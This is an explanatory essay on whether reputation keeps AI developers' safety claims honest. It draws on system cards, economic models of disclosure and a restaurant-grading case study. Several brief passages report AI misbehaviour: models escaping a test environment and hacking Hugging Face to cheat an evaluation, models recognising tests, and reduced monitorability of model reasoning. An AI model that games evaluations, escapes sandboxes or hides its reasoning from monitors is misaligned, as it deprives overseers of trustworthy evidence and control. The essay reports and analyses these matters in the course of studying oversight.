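# Can reputation keep AI companies' safety claims honest?

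## What a published safety claim is and who can check it

A safety claim is a company's published statement about how dangerous its AI models are, how it tested them, what safeguards they have or what it will do if a later model proves more dangerous. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish such claims. Legislators, corporate buyers and investors rely on them and often have to take the company's word for them. Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

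Reputation, like the law, gives a company a reason to tell the truth, since a company caught in a false claim may lose the trust of people whose money, votes or work it needs. But that reason matters only where somebody can find out that a claim is false, which depends on the kind of claim.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a safety claim as a public statement that a very capable general-purpose model is safe, that people can control it or that its developer has reduced the risks to society. Governments, standards bodies or buyers must also be likely to act on the statement. The definition covers only normative claims, meaning claims that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards suffice. It excludes a bare test score unless whoever reports the score uses it to argue for a release.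 A wider definition is more useful for questions of honesty, because a company can also misreport a score, misdescribe a test or break a promise.

### Where the claims appear

The safety framework, the most general of the documents, is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a framework should justify how the company's practices keep risk at an acceptable level. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Eight state conditions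 under which the company would halt development. All twelve provide for their own revision, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

A company publishes a system card (some say "model card") with a particular model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Separate sections cover evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Companies can revise cards after publication. OpenAI (2026) recorded in the Astra card's change log that it had revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because the earlier run was misconfigured. Anthropic also publishes periodic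 risk reports, which give detailed arguments for conclusions that its system cards state in one line.

Incident reports are companies' accounts of things that went wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* briefly summarizes the incident. If an incident has a victim outside the company, the victim may have its own records, whereas outsiders rarely have records of a laboratory test.

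Another kind of published safety claim is the blog assurance, a short statement that the public is more likely to see than any other kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra presents the launch in seven numbered points. Such statements can include unfavorable findings as well as promotion. One of the seven points is that Astra's "monitorability" has decreased, which means that OpenAI's monitors have a harder time detecting misconduct from the model's written reasoning.

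### Four kinds of claim

Any of these documents may mix four kinds of statement, and the kinds differ in what an outsider would need to check them.

The most familiar kind of safety claim is a measured result. In its overview, OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would need the tasks, the logs of what both models did and the rule for raising a flag to confirm the figure, and OpenAI holds all of these. A score on a public benchmark is far easier to check, since anyone with access to the model can run the questions again. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that checking a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on the HarmBench test also requires the protocol for judging answers, the scoring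 rubric and the exact version of the model, as well as the prompt set.

Rerunning a test confirms the score but doesn't show what it means. Anthropic conceded this in a November 2026 research post, reported in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" ("eval" is short for evaluation). The company wrote that even the order of the answer options can change the results. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than the model before it. An outsider could therefore reproduce a good score exactly and still learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

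Companies also make claims about how they tested. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it examined the model's behaviour as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". Customers cannot repeat that test, because the model they can buy has the safeguards switched on. A checker needs either the model without those safeguards or the records of the original test. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that every author add a scope statement giving the version of the model tested, the test environment, the surrounding components and the uncertainty.

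The two versions of a model can behave very differently. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risk, had access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October, three weeks before the public release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Every version with production safeguards refused every request. An early version with the separate biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of them, whereas the earlier pre-release models that SecureBio had tested without filters refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Someone testing only the production version would have seen no sign of the early version's weakness.

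Judgements are even harder to check. The Opus 5.5 card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers the reader to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. The report bases that rating on a chain of eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Some of these claims draw on experiments and monitoring records, but the one about threat modelling is a judgement about other judgements. The report also covers a model that outsiders could not use. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July, the report's coverage date, was an internal one that the company calls "Model 2".

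So an outsider who wanted to test the word "low" would need internal logs and unreleased models, and would then have to agree with the reasoning. Two months before the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described another of its models, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". Nobody outside the company can measure the difference between "low" and "very low". Waiting does not help much either, because a year without catastrophe is likely whether the yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in twenty. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, even Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its own ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

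A promise about future conduct can be the easiest of the four to check, because often a reader only has to look online for what was promised and when it appeared. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to publishing a report on sabotage risk for later, more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in early February 2026, and the promised report followed on 10 February. In it Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible". Anyone could confirm that the company had published the report, whether or not they agreed with its conclusion.

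How well outsiders can check a promise depends on its wording. On the same day, 10 February, Anthropic amended the Opus 4.6 card, which had said the commitment covered "all future models" above Opus 4.5's capabilities. The company restored the word "frontier" before "models", as in the original commitment. The correction was open and accurate, but it also narrowed the set of models for which a report is due. Other promises depend on a judgement. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's framework, which rules out deploying a model of "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Outsiders can eventually learn whether OpenAI deployed such a model, but not whether it had minimized the risks sufficiently.

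A checkable claim is one that outsiders can confirm or refute with the access they actually have. If the audience cannot judge a claim even after using the product, it is a credence claim, a term adapted from economists' "credence goods" (buyers can judge a search good before purchase and an experience good in use). Vishwarupe and colleagues rate reproducibility as high for ordinary machine-learning results, low for safety evaluations and near zero for the overall conclusion of a model card. They call this pattern an "evidential inversion" because the claims with the largest consequences have the least evidence that anyone else can rerun. The ratings are their own judgments, drawn from transparency surveys rather than a count of attempted replications, so they are better read as a ranking than as measurements. Safety concerns also explain part of the pattern, since publishing a company's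 full test for help with biological weapons would itself be hazardous.

Outsiders do not all have the same access. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss models that companies use for their own research, where the public sees least. They propose that companies give the public summaries and give the sensitive detail to trusted third parties and regulators. Those third parties and regulators could then check a company's claims, but the public would have to trust them. A company that says nothing also avoids a risk the paper acknowledges, that honest disclosure can hurt its standing, for instance by revealing that its models work with little human oversight.

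### Who is listening, and what they can withhold

Customers can refuse to buy. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, warns that a dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. But the dispute was about which military uses Anthropic would allow, and it could reduce sales even if the company had said nothing false. Lost sales after a controversy are therefore weak evidence that customers punish false safety claims in particular.

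Investors can withhold capital, and AI companies need a lot of it. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share offering of 19 November 2026.

The public and the press control political tolerance, the willingness of voters and lawmakers to let a company operate largely as it likes. That tolerance can shrink quickly. In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Representative Greg Casar of Texas then called on Democrats to make oversight of the laboratories a priority, according to IBTimes UK.

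Researchers at rival companies and elsewhere are the readers best equipped to spot a weak test, and they can give a company their esteem or withhold it. Just before Anthropic's share offering, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel and Turing laureates, signed a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported this in a newsletter published by the Center for AI Safety, which also led the statement. Candour can earn esteem too. Mowshowitz, an independent writer who reads system cards closely, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though he doubted that OpenAI's precautions would be enough.

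Staff may see logs and unreleased models that no one else can, which makes them the hardest audience to mislead. They can respond to a false claim by refusing to work or speaking out, but they depend on the company for their pay. Customers and investors control far more money but see much less of the evidence. For a false claim about internal testing to reduce a company's sales, the information usually has to reach customers from someone with inside access.

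### Penalties of reputation and penalties of law

A reputational penalty is what a company loses because others trust it less, apart from fines, damages and the cost of repairs. If a bank cancels a contract because it no longer believes a supplier's system cards, the supplier's lost revenue is a reputational penalty. Any compensation a court orders the supplier to pay the bank is a legal penalty. Anthropic's prospectus lists both risks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the warning that failing to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand and business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the warning that people could sue over harm the company's models cause.

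California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a breach that would once have damaged only a company's reputation may now also break the law. The effects of reputation and law still need to be considered separately. If a company keeps its word because it fears a fine, that is evidence of the fine's effect, but we don't know whether concern for its reputation would have been enough.

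Four questions make it possible to compare one episode with another:

1. What did the company claim? The exact words and the date matter, as the missing "frontier" in the Opus 4.6 card shows.
2. Who could check it? This means people with the necessary access at the time, leaving aside anyone who obtained it only after a scandal.
3. What did it cost the company? The answer should say which audience withheld what, and should keep lost trust apart from legal penalties and from anger about something else.
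4. What changed afterwards? The company may have corrected the claim, altered its conduct or let more outsiders in. It may also have made its next claim vaguer, which would leave the public with less to check than before.

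## When reputation keeps a company honest: the economic argument

Whether the fear of losing customers keeps a seller honest depends largely on what buyers can find out. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can judge before purchase, from experience goods, whose quality they can judge only after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. For example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs, but it would also run if the mechanic had changed one cheap part and lied about the rest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and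 Computer Specialists* (2006) observes that even after the bill is paid, customers still worry that the work was unnecessary or never done.

An AI model has qualities of all these kinds. A software firm can look up the price before signing a contract and will learn within weeks whether the model writes working code. But it may use the model for years without learning whether the developer properly tested the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons.

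Competition pushes developers to fix the faults that customers notice, such as made-up answers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition does much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because spending on prevention gives a company no reliable market advantage. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, recommends compulsory insurance, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on that recommendation.

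### The honesty condition

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when repeat business can enforce a promise without a court. In their model, buyers pay more than the product costs to make, and they stop buying if the seller breaks its promise. The seller keeps its promise if the future profit it would lose, discounted to today's value, is greater than what it would gain by cheating. The high price is essential because a seller that earns nothing extra on future sales loses no profit when buyers leave.

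A version for safety claims needs five quantities. Let p be the trust premium, the extra profit a company earns each period because people believe it. Let g be what it gains in a period by overstating its safety work, perhaps by releasing a model before finishing the tests it describes. Outsiders catch the overstatement with probability q, and the company then permanently loses a share s of its premium, starting in the next period. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of profit a period from now.

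A company that outsiders have caught loses s·p in every later period. The next period's loss is worth d·s·p today, the one after that d²·s·p, and so on, and these add up to d·s·p/(1 − d). Outsiders catch only a fraction q of overstatements, so the expected loss is q times that sum. Honesty pays if

d·q·s·p / (1 − d) ≥ g

A company might earn a premium of 10 per period from its reputation and stand to gain 4 by overstating a result. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future premiums are worth 90 today. If the result is a benchmark score that anyone can rerun, outsiders might catch an overstatement 80% of the time, and the company might then lose a tenth of its future premiums. The expected loss is 7.2, which exceeds the gain, so the company does better to be honest. If the company ran the test in private, the chance of discovery might be only 5%. Even if discovery reduced the premium by three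 times as much, the expected loss would be 1.35, and the company would do better to overstate.

| Case | q | s | d | Expected loss | Gain from overstating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable score | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Hidden test | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 4 |
| Checkable score, race soon settled | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a real AI company, but they show how the quantities trade off. To make honesty pay in the case of the hidden test, outsiders would have to raise the chance of discovery from 5% to about 15%, or withdraw nearly 90% of the premium upon discovery. Improving detection seems easier. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by Brundage, proposes rewarding whistleblowers who report false claims, for example by revealing that a laboratory chose which model to show its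 auditors in order to deceive them. Such rewards would work by raising q, the chance of discovery.

The bottom row of the table describes a company that expects the race to build the most capable AI to end soon. The company has a low discount factor, 0.6, because it doubts that the premium will matter for long, whether it wins or loses. The future premium is therefore worth 15 today, compared with 90 before, and the expected loss falls to 1.2. Even if detection were certain, the loss would be only 1.5. With the other numbers unchanged, a company would report a checkable score honestly only if its discount factor were at least 0.83.

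Some AI companies may well be this impatient. Trout points to start-ups that run at large losses and must show rapid growth to keep their investors, and to executives who describe the race in existential terms. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn that models firms in such a race. Competition can also reduce the premium. Trout cites earlier theoretical work which found that reputation does less for product safety as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike.

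MacLeod, reviewing research on contracts that cannot cover every eventuality, concludes that how efficiently the repeat-purchase mechanism works depends heavily on what people are trading. The same company could therefore have good reason to be honest about its benchmark scores but little reason to be honest about its private tests.

### When silence counts against a company

A company can also withhold a bad result without saying anything false. The honesty condition does not cover this case because there is no overstatement to catch. But Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under some conditions others can infer from a company's silence that it is hiding a bad result.

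Suppose that a company's safeguards stop 90%, 60% or 30% of attacks, with each figure equally likely. Every company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost, and customers trust a company in proportion to the figure they expect. If all companies stay silent, customers expect 60%, so a company at 90% gains by publishing. Once the companies at 90% publish, customers know that a silent company is at 60% or 30%, and they expect 45%. A company at 60% then gains by publishing too. Only companies at 30% are left, so customers can infer their figure even if they stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for safety tests, companies would publish their results without a law requiring it.

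The pressure to publish bad results breaks down if customers don't know whether a company has a result to hide, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). For example, six of twelve companies might never have tested their safeguards, while the other six found that theirs stop 90%, 60% or 30% of attacks, with two companies at each level. The four with results of 90% or 60% publish. The silent group then contains the two companies at 30% and the six untested ones, whose safeguards stop 60% of attacks on average. Customers who reason correctly expect a silent company's safeguards to stop 52.5% of attacks. The two weak companies are therefore far better off than if they had published, and the untested companies lose some trust because customers can't distinguish them from the weak ones.

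Readers of AI safety reports often can't tell whether a company has left out test results. A system card that describes ten tests looks the same whether the company ran ten or fifteen. If every company had to run the tests on a published list, readers could see which results were missing.

Readers may also fail to draw the inference even when they know that a result exists. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a lab experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could only report it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, knew that the sender had seen the number and then had to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

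In theory, senders should report every number from 2 upwards, and receivers should take silence to mean 1. Senders did report high numbers, but they often withheld low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, so senders gained by withholding low numbers. Receivers did better when they got repeated feedback on the true numbers. Readers of safety reports rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out. In the safeguards example, if half the customers ignored the silence and went on expecting 60%, a company at 30% could stay silent and customers would expect 45% on average.

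### Claims that nobody can prove

Unraveling also requires companies to prove what they disclose. Much of what they publish about safety is closer to what economists call cheap talk, statements that a speaker can make freely and a listener cannot verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such talk can carry some information if the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing, and that it carries less as their interests diverge.

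In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here the number could be a model's safety, and the company wants readers to act as if it were 0.1 higher than it is. Readers couldn't rely on an exact figure, because they would expect the company to inflate it. But the company can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. Readers will then assume the midpoint of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A company whose true number is 0.2 would like readers to believe 0.3. It tells the truth and says "below", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. If the company wanted readers to overestimate the number by 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing from any message it sent.

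The result offers one reason an honest risk assessment might use a coarse word such as "low" instead of a figure. It also shows that how much readers can learn depends on the company's motives. A company that wants to look as safe as possible whatever the truth would always choose the most flattering message, and readers would learn nothing from it. Companies have some interest in accurate beliefs, since a customer who relies too heavily on a weak safeguard may cause an accident and blame the developer. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong that interest is.

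Adding some honest companies to a market does not necessarily help. In *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, Streb and Torrens (2012) model a market in which some sellers dislike saying what they do not mean. These sellers made trade more likely only under a "traceability" condition, which kept others from profiting by pretending to be honest. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, similarly argues that an AI company's declaration of ethical principles is informative only if companies that make such declarations reliably behave differently from companies that do not. Costly declarations are harder to fake, but Rosenstock warns that a company may be unable to make them and still compete.

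*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses how a state could use costly signals to show another state that it would not use powerful AI to dominate it. The paper adapts earlier models of how states show resolve in a crisis. A state can tie its hands, so that it faces a penalty if it later breaks its word, or it can sink costs, accepting a loss immediately whatever it does later. An AI company would tie its hands by signing a contract that fined it for releasing an untested model. If it made the same promise in a blog post, it could break it with no penalty except damage to its reputation.

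### A reputation held in common

The honesty condition assumes that the company that misleads people bears the whole loss of trust. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) deals with groups whose members outsiders cannot fully tell apart. In such a group, each member's reputation depends partly on how the others have behaved, and the group's bad reputation can last after the members who caused it have left.

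In the worked example, the company lost 7.2 in trust by overstating a benchmark score. If readers cannot tell three companies apart and spread that loss equally among them, each loses 2.4, including the two that did nothing wrong. The company that overstated still gains 4, so overstating benefits it even when the claim can be checked.

Trout applies this reasoning to AI. Customers can compare the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly easily, but businesses struggle to assess what a complex system might do once they have deployed it widely. They may instead judge a developer by what they think of the whole industry. A careless developer can then free-ride on its competitors' precautions, and one disaster could damage them all.

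Trout's main comparison is with American nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plant owners realised that the public would judge them together, so they set up a body to inspect plants and press the laggards to improve. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though it was backed by federal regulators who could revoke a plant's licence. The owners also had a reason to keep bad news quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. A shared reputation can therefore lead companies to help hide their competitors' problems as well as press them to improve.

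The comparison with power utilities is limited because AI companies differ more in their public image, and some of them advertise the difference. A company that can persuade customers it is safer than its rivals bears more of the loss when it misleads them, so it has more reason to be honest. Trout acknowledges that no AI disaster on this scale had occurred, so it was unknown whether the public would blame one developer or all of them.

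### The penalty on candour

Reputation can also hurt the more careful company. Suppose each safety test has a 10% chance of producing an alarming result. A company that runs two tests has a 19% chance of getting at least one alarming result, while a company that runs twenty has an 88% chance. If both publish everything, and journalists and customers simply count the alarming results, the company that tested more will probably look more dangerous, even if the two models are identical.

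This penalty raises g in the honesty condition, because a company that overstates also avoids the cost of admitting bad news. If admitting it would cost 4 in lost sales and the original gain was also 4, overstating is worth 8. The expected loss of 7.2 on the checkable score is then too small to keep the company honest.

A company can avoid having to choose between lying and admitting bad news by not running the test. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company's safeguards might stop 90%, 60% or 30% of attacks, and that the law requires companies to publish any results they have but does not require them to test. A company that does not yet know its figure would, on average, publish 60% if it tested. Customers will also expect 60% from a company that has not tested, because they know it has no result to hide. Testing therefore costs money without raising trust on average, so a company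 that cares only about its reputation will not test. A company might still test for other reasons, such as to find and fix faults.

Brundage notes that companies worry that sharing too much will harm them commercially, reputationally and legally. A common rule would help, because no company would take the risk alone. Outside auditors could also help by confirming a claim without publishing all the evidence behind it. Expert readers can help by asking how many tests a company ran before judging it by the number of bad results. But customers and voters, who can impose larger penalties, are less likely to read that closely.

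### Models of the press, suppliers and rivals

Several recent papers apply this reasoning to AI developers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues asked whether press coverage alone could make developers build safe products. In their model, developers choose to build safe or unsafe AI, and users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news outlet that guesses at random, or pay for an outlet that investigates. Over time, developers and users copy the strategies that earn the most.

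In the model's basic settings, a developer earns 0.4 from each user who adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.1. The careful outlet is right 90% of the time. If every user followed it, a safe developer would sell to nine users in ten and earn 0.26 on average after paying for safety, while an unsafe one would sell to one in ten and earn 0.04. Safety would then be clearly more profitable. It stops being more profitable if the outlet is too inaccurate, its reports cost users more than about 0.35, or safety costs developers more than about 0.25.

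Success also depends on the population's initial mixture of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from about 1.17 million starting mixtures. In 38.6% of them, every developer ended up building unsafe products and no user adopted any. In the rest, trust tended to move in cycles. Once careful reporting had made most products safe, users stopped paying for reports they no longer seemed to need. Unsafe developers then took advantage, and the reports became valuable again. In a second version of the model, with a limited number of players who occasionally tried new strategies at random, the population could recover even after all products had become unsafe and users had stopped adopting them.

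The model's most doubtful assumption for safety claims is that a reporter who spends enough can usually find out whether a product is safe. That may hold for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a test whose records never leave the company. The model also counts harm to the user but not to society at large. The developers in the model make no claims, so it shows how the press might reward safe conduct but not whether the press would catch a false statement. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), which uses a related model that includes regulators, found that journalists who investigate developers can support safe development even where the regulators are ineffective.

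The company that makes a model may not be the one that loses trust when the model fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that sells access to a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the main economic model, Tsoy assumes that the developer suffers no direct reputational loss. Under that assumption, the developer may invest too little in safety because its fees do not reflect the full benefit. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks. The assumption of no direct reputational loss would be too strong for a developer whose name customers know, but it fits one whose model is hidden inside another company's product.

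Rival developers are an audience too, and their trust matters if companies are to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each keep to a safe pace or race ahead. Each discovers the other's cheating only after a delay, by which time the cheater has built up a lasting lead. If the danger is great enough, the firms can sustain the safe pace however long the delay, and if it is small enough they cannot sustain it at all. In between, cooperation depends on how quickly each firm can detect the other's cheating, much as honesty depends on q. Even when the firms could sustain the safe pace, both may still race, whatever the delay.

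A company that keeps a promise of restraint while others race may achieve little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the risk their speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the critical period of development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. In the model, one laboratory's restraint does not slow the others, because they still gain as much from speed. A reputation for restraint would have to win that laboratory enough customers or investors to make up for what it loses by slowing down.

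Rivals may also suspect a company of exaggerating danger to slow them down, which is the reverse of the usual worry about safety claims. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two laboratories, each with private evidence about danger, that must decide whether to fund a safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Both may demand very strong evidence before they act because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning can fail to produce joint action. A laboratory that shares only the most alarming part of its evidence can undermine trust in the rest. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

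A public accident would be harder to dismiss as a manoeuvre, but it might not change companies' behaviour much either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster would make companies more aware of the danger without changing the rewards for winning. A company that believed its system was safer than its rival's might even speed up. The paper assumes a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, and its conclusion would be weaker if several companies could prosper at once. Under that assumption, an accident would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

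## How reputation worked in industries that have been measured

Researchers can measure what a false claim costs a firm only if they have an independent record of the truth. A few older industries have such records, from health inspectors, pollution laboratories and securities regulators. Studies of these industries have estimated how much firms lose when the truth comes out, and suggest that firms lose much more for harming their customers and investors than for harming strangers.

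### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene is close to a credence good, since diners rarely see the kitchen and often can't tell which meal made them ill. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored kitchens for years, but restaurants did not have to show diners the scores. That changed after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in November 1997. Starting on 16 January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card at its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the numerical score.

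Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspection records with confidential sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect, so customers' own experience gave restaurants little reason to clean up.

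Customers responded to hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows. Where posting was compulsory, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before the cards, those with a B took in 0.7% more, and those with a C took in about 1% less. For an average restaurant, with revenue of about $260,000 a year, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. Average hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points.

Some cities within the county were slow to adopt the ordinance, and restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to display it. If unraveling worked, diners would have treated a missing card as a sign of a bad grade. Scores in these cities rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as under compulsory posting, but this is weak evidence for unraveling because restaurants may have been preparing for compulsory posting. Jin and Leslie detected no difference in revenue between restaurants with good and bad grades.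 They suggest that diners had heard only about the compulsory rule and assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Dye's model of disclosure predicts that unraveling fails in this situation.

The cards also changed how inspectors behaved. Scores had followed a smooth curve before 1998, but afterwards an unusual number were exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short, which would mean that part of the improvement in Los Angeles was lenient marking, even though the inspectors worked for the government and the restaurants did not choose them. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho of Stanford Law School later found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

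### The dispute over food poisoning

Jin and Leslie used hospital records to test whether kitchens had really become cleaner. Admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998, while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model, they estimated that compulsory posting reduced these admissions by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

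Ho and colleagues had relied on the result when planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle. They noticed that food-poisoning admissions varied too much from year to year for their trial to detect even a 20% effect, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to see why it had been possible to detect one there. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added cases of illness that doctors and laboratories must report to the state.

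The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit Southern California and peaked around 1994, just before the original study's data began. Investigators traced it mainly to contaminated eggs. Salmonella accounted for 61% of the food-related admissions in the study, so the end of the outbreak may explain much of the fall in 1998. Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the other counties of Southern California, where grading policy had not changed, and found an "effect" of the same size. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

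The original equation also had a flaw. A sound comparison subtracts two kinds of change that have nothing to do with grades, namely the change in food poisoning elsewhere and the change in other digestive illnesses:

effect = (F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere)

F is the change in food-related admissions and D is the change in other digestive admissions, both in logarithms. F was −0.19 (a fall of about 17%) in both Los Angeles and the comparison area, the rest of Southern California. D was 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the comparison area, so the effect is close to zero. The original equation allowed only one trend for both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles. With the same data, it averages the fall in food-related admissions and the rise in other digestive admissions there to get −0.05, and gives an effect of −0.28.

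In their 2019 reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie report that admissions in Los Angeles still fell clearly relative to central and Northern California, but not relative to the rest of Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho write in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that Jin and Leslie accept the corrected equation as more trustworthy but suggest the Los Angeles policy may also have made food safer in the surrounding counties. Handan-Nader and Ho find this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. The supposed effect also appeared across the whole region within the first quarter of 1998, although inspectors needed months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles.

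The outbreak is the better explanation, though this does not prove that the cards had no effect on health. Ho and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that sound research designs cannot reliably detect even substantial effects in such erratic data. The reanalysis did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, supports the view that customers respond to hygiene scores. When the review site Yelp began to show the scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

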